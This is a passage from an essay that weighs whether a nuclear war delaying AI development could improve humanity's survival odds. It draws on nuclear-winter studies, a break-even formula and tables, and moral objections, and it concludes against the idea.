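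Wildfires offer some evidence, and both sides cite them. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and stayed for months, which shows that soot can get there. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the table.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the two camps have followed institutional lines since the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian laboratories tend to predict severe cooling, and those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear arsenal has shaped their judgment. He may be right, but that doesn't settle how a modern city would burn. The National Academies did not side with either camp, and stressed that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the crop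 failures. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

The Los Alamos results are not very reassuring about a war between Russia and the United States. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* notes that the team modelled only fission weapons, while the two largest arsenals consist of much more powerful thermonuclear ones. The National Academies' review also left out radioactive fallout.

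A milder nuclear winter would not clearly strengthen the case for delay. If Los Alamos is right that the winter would be milder, more people would survive, but more engineers, trade and working governments would survive too, so AI development would resume sooner.

### Would humanity recover?

Even the largest war in the table leaves about a billion people alive. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, asked whether survivors like these might die out within a generation. She imagined a catastrophe that killed 90 per cent of people, wrecked roads and power lines and brought on a nuclear winter, and judged extinction very unlikely. Leftover food and supplies would keep some people alive for one to ten years or more while they learned to farm and fish. Temperatures might fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by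 only 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so farming would probably still work in Australia and New Zealand. She expects extinction to become the more likely outcome only if the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

Part of her confidence comes from the way survivors would scatter. If *n* groups each have a probability *p* of dying out, and what happens to one has no effect on the rest, then:

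chance that every group dies out = pⁿ

If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of every group dying out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000, even if each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be 45 per cent, but it is hard to believe that groups of that size would nearly always die out.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the groups' fates are independent, because a long winter or a new disease could strike all of them at once. Rodriguez acknowledges this and calls her work a first step. She spent only two or three hours on whether survivors of the 90 per cent catastrophe could farm.

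Her estimates also leave out slower ways for humanity to lose its future, such as a second catastrophe, permanent stagnation or permanent tyranny. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats war between great powers mainly as a risk factor, something that makes other existential risks worse. For example, governments fighting for survival might develop biological weapons, and a ruined health system would struggle to contain an outbreak. A fair estimate of the war's danger has to include these slower and indirect risks.

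### The break-even point

Three numbers decide whether the war would improve humanity's chances:

- *q* is the chance that AI ends humanity if there is no war.
- *r* is the share of that chance that the delay removes.
- *c* is the chance that the war itself ends humanity or leaves it unable to recover.

Without the war, humanity survives with a probability of 1 − q. With the war, people have to survive both the war and the reduced danger from AI, so the probability is (1 − c) × (1 − q(1 − r)). The second figure is higher only if:

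qr(1 − c) > c(1 − q)

The left side is the chance that the war saves people whom AI would have killed. The right side is the chance that the war destroys people whom AI would have spared. Rearranging the formula gives the largest *c* at which the war would break even:

c = qr ÷ (1 − q + qr)

| Chance that AI ends humanity (q) | Share the delay removes (r) | The war's own risk (c) must be below |
|---|---|---|
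| 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 90% | 20% | 64% |

If the delay removed all the danger from AI, *r* would be 100 per cent and the limit on *c* would equal *q*. So the war cannot improve the odds of survival if it is more likely than AI to end humanity.

We can check this argument against the 2022 forecasting tournament. Dividing the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of nuclear extinction by their estimate of the chance of nuclear catastrophe gives a *c* of 1.9 per cent, while their *q* was 0.38 per cent. For the experts, *c* was 6.9 per cent and *q* was 3 per cent. On either group's figures, the war would make extinction more likely even if the delay made AI perfectly safe.

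If AGI arrives by 2070, the estimates of *q* rise to 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for AI experts, still below *c* in both cases. But the difference between the experts' *q* and *c* is then too small to mean much, especially as the two numbers come from different specialists and from dividing one median by another.

The argument is much stronger for people who are nearly sure that AI will kill everyone. Someone who puts *q* at 90 per cent and *r* at 20 per cent could accept a war that was more likely than not to end humanity. The idea therefore appeals mainly to the most pessimistic, and its conclusion is only as reliable as their estimate of *q*.

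Even they can't choose *r* and *c* separately, because both depend on the kind of war. A regional war far from the chip industry would probably leave humanity able to recover, but it would delay AI by two years at most, which gives researchers little extra time. Only a full exchange might delay AI by decades, and it has the highest *c*.

### Would the survivors handle AI better?

The delay could also make AI more dangerous, in which case *r* is negative. Suppose *q* is 50 per cent and *c* is 5 per cent. If the delay removes a fifth of the danger from AI, humanity's chance of survival rises from 50 to 57 per cent. If a more hostile post-war world instead makes AI a tenth more dangerous, the chance falls to 43 per cent. When *r* is negative, the war would reduce the chance of survival even if the war itself could not end humanity.

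There are good reasons to expect a hostile world after a nuclear war. Many AI safety researchers work in and around San Francisco and London, which could be targets or lose power and food. Much of their funding comes from a few technology fortunes that might not survive a financial market collapse. The American and Chinese officials who are now setting up a channel for AI incidents would be enemies or dead. Published AI research would survive, but testing institutes could lose their staff, and governments that no longer talked to each other could not negotiate treaties. Survivors could therefore recover the ability to build AI before they recovered the means to govern it. If compute came back quickly, a hardware overhang would give them even less time to prepare.

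The surviving powers might instead be more fearful and hostile, and so rush towards powerful AI with less care. One side of a discussion in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* expects this, while the other replies that people who had lived through such a catastrophe might fear dangerous technology and work hard to avoid another disaster. *Would democracy and good values recover* considers a war that starts because a country panics about falling behind in AI, and that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. It argues that we should be quite unsure whether the values and institutions that followed would be better or worse than ours.

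The answer probably depends on how much survives. After a limited war, many of the same governments would still be in power, more afraid of each other than before, and they could restart their AI projects within a few years. In that case *r* is more likely to be negative than positive. After a full exchange, a different society might face the decision about AGI generations later, and probably no one could predict what it would choose. One forum commenter expected military aristocracies to rule hungry populations until, perhaps 2,000 years later, people were again deciding whether to allow AGI.

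Time alone would not make AI safe. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that humanity was not on track to be much readier in the foreseeable future. Civilisation was intact then, and the number of researchers was growing. For a delay caused by nuclear war to help, the survivors would have to make better progress than that after the war had killed many of those researchers.

### The deaths that the formula leaves out

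The formula counts only whether humanity survives. It gives the same result for a war that kills 5 billion people as for one that kills 50 million if *q*, *r* and *c* are the same.

In the more hopeful example above, the chance of survival rose by seven percentage points. For the roughly 8 billion people alive today, that equals about 560 million lives saved on average, roughly a ninth of the 5 billion that a full nuclear exchange could kill. The gain would offset those deaths only if we counted about 71 billion people (5 billion ÷ 0.07), nearly all of them not yet born, and treated a person who never exists as a loss equal to a person who starves. Many philosophers reject that equivalence.

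People who accept both steps usually think the future could hold trillions of people. The deaths from a nuclear war then hardly change the total, but the same would be true of the deaths from almost any other atrocity that seemed to raise the chance of survival by a fraction of a percentage point. Many readers see that as a reason to distrust the method.

### Does preventing nuclear war bring AI closer?

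Someone who rejects the idea of a useful war could still worry that preventing nuclear war speeds up AI. If a nuclear war would delay AI, then people who prevent one do, on average, bring AI forward, but the effect is small.

*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food, cites two models that estimate the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. If such a war would delay AI by ten years, the expected delay is 0.049 × 10 = 0.49 years, or about six months. Halving the yearly risk would roughly halve the expected delay, so AI would arrive about three months sooner on average.

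The average hides two very different outcomes, because there is a 95 per cent chance of no war and no delay. It also changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Yearly chance of war | Delay if it happens | Expected delay over five years | How much sooner AI comes if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1% | 30 years | 18 months | 9 months |
| 0.26% | 10 years | 6 to 7 weeks | About 3 weeks |
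| 0.05% | 10 years | 9 days | 5 days |

The last two rows use the yearly chances that experts and superforecasters gave in 2024 for a nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths. Many wars of that size would delay AI by much less than ten years, so even these small figures are probably too high.

No single programme is likely to halve the risk of nuclear war. Experts thought that spending $500 million to promote a secure communications network between leaders would remove about 2.5 per cent of the risk. Even if the chance of war were 1 per cent a year, that reduction would bring AI forward by four or five days. A donor who spent that much on preventing nuclear war would therefore have no reason to worry about speeding up AI. The same work might also make AI safer by keeping open the contacts between rivals that any agreement on AI would need.

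### Slowing AI on purpose

If delay is valuable, people can get it without a war. Even in the 1 per cent example, a three-month pause by all the leading developers would make up for the expected delay lost by halving the nuclear risk. Researchers would stay alive and in their jobs, and the developers could end the pause if it went badly. In the formula, *c* is close to zero for a deliberate slowdown, so the slowdown improves humanity's chances whenever *r* is positive.

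A deliberate slowdown could still have a negative *r*, for example if careful companies stopped while careless ones caught up. It is also hard to organise, and in 2026 companies paused for only weeks at a time. A full nuclear exchange would stop everyone at once, which no treaty has ever done. But the difficulty of agreeing to a pause is a reason to work on diplomacy and inspection, and a nuclear war would make both harder.

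A deliberate slowdown also lets people choose what to slow. Governments could limit the largest training runs while safety research, medicine and ordinary software carried on. A war would stop work indiscriminately, including the safety experiments that make a delay useful.

### Objections that do not depend on the sums

Many people would reject the war even if the formula favoured it, partly because it would use its victims as a means to an end. A farmer in Bangladesh who starved in a nuclear winter would have had no part in building AI and no say in the war. Many moral theories forbid killing innocent people to benefit others, however large the benefit.

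The decision would also depend on one group's private estimate of *q*. People who are certain of disaster have been wrong before. During the Cold War, some said that nuclear annihilation would be better than the worldwide victory of communism, and few people today wish they had acted on that belief. If a strong enough fear of AI could justify a nuclear war, so could a strong enough fear of anything else, and the most frightened group could decide for everyone.

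Some duties come from a person's role. *Opposing Forced Displacement and Nuclear War is a Professional Obligation* argues that health workers must use their evidence and moral authority against nuclear war, because they have a duty to protect life and health. A doctor treats a patient without first asking whether the patient's death might have useful effects elsewhere. Officials who control nuclear weapons have a similar duty to the people they are supposed to protect.

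Some philosophers hold that a duty not to kill gives way when keeping it would lead to a great enough disaster, and human extinction is the obvious candidate. But to justify killing on those grounds, they would need to be confident that the disaster was coming and that the killing would prevent it. Informed people's estimates of the danger from AI range from a fraction of a per cent to near certainty, and nobody knows whether *r* is even positive.

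These objections don't apply to a donor who funds AI safety because she thinks her money does more good there. She can't fund everything, and choosing one good cause over another harms nobody. The objections would apply if she withheld money from nuclear work because she hoped for a nuclear war.
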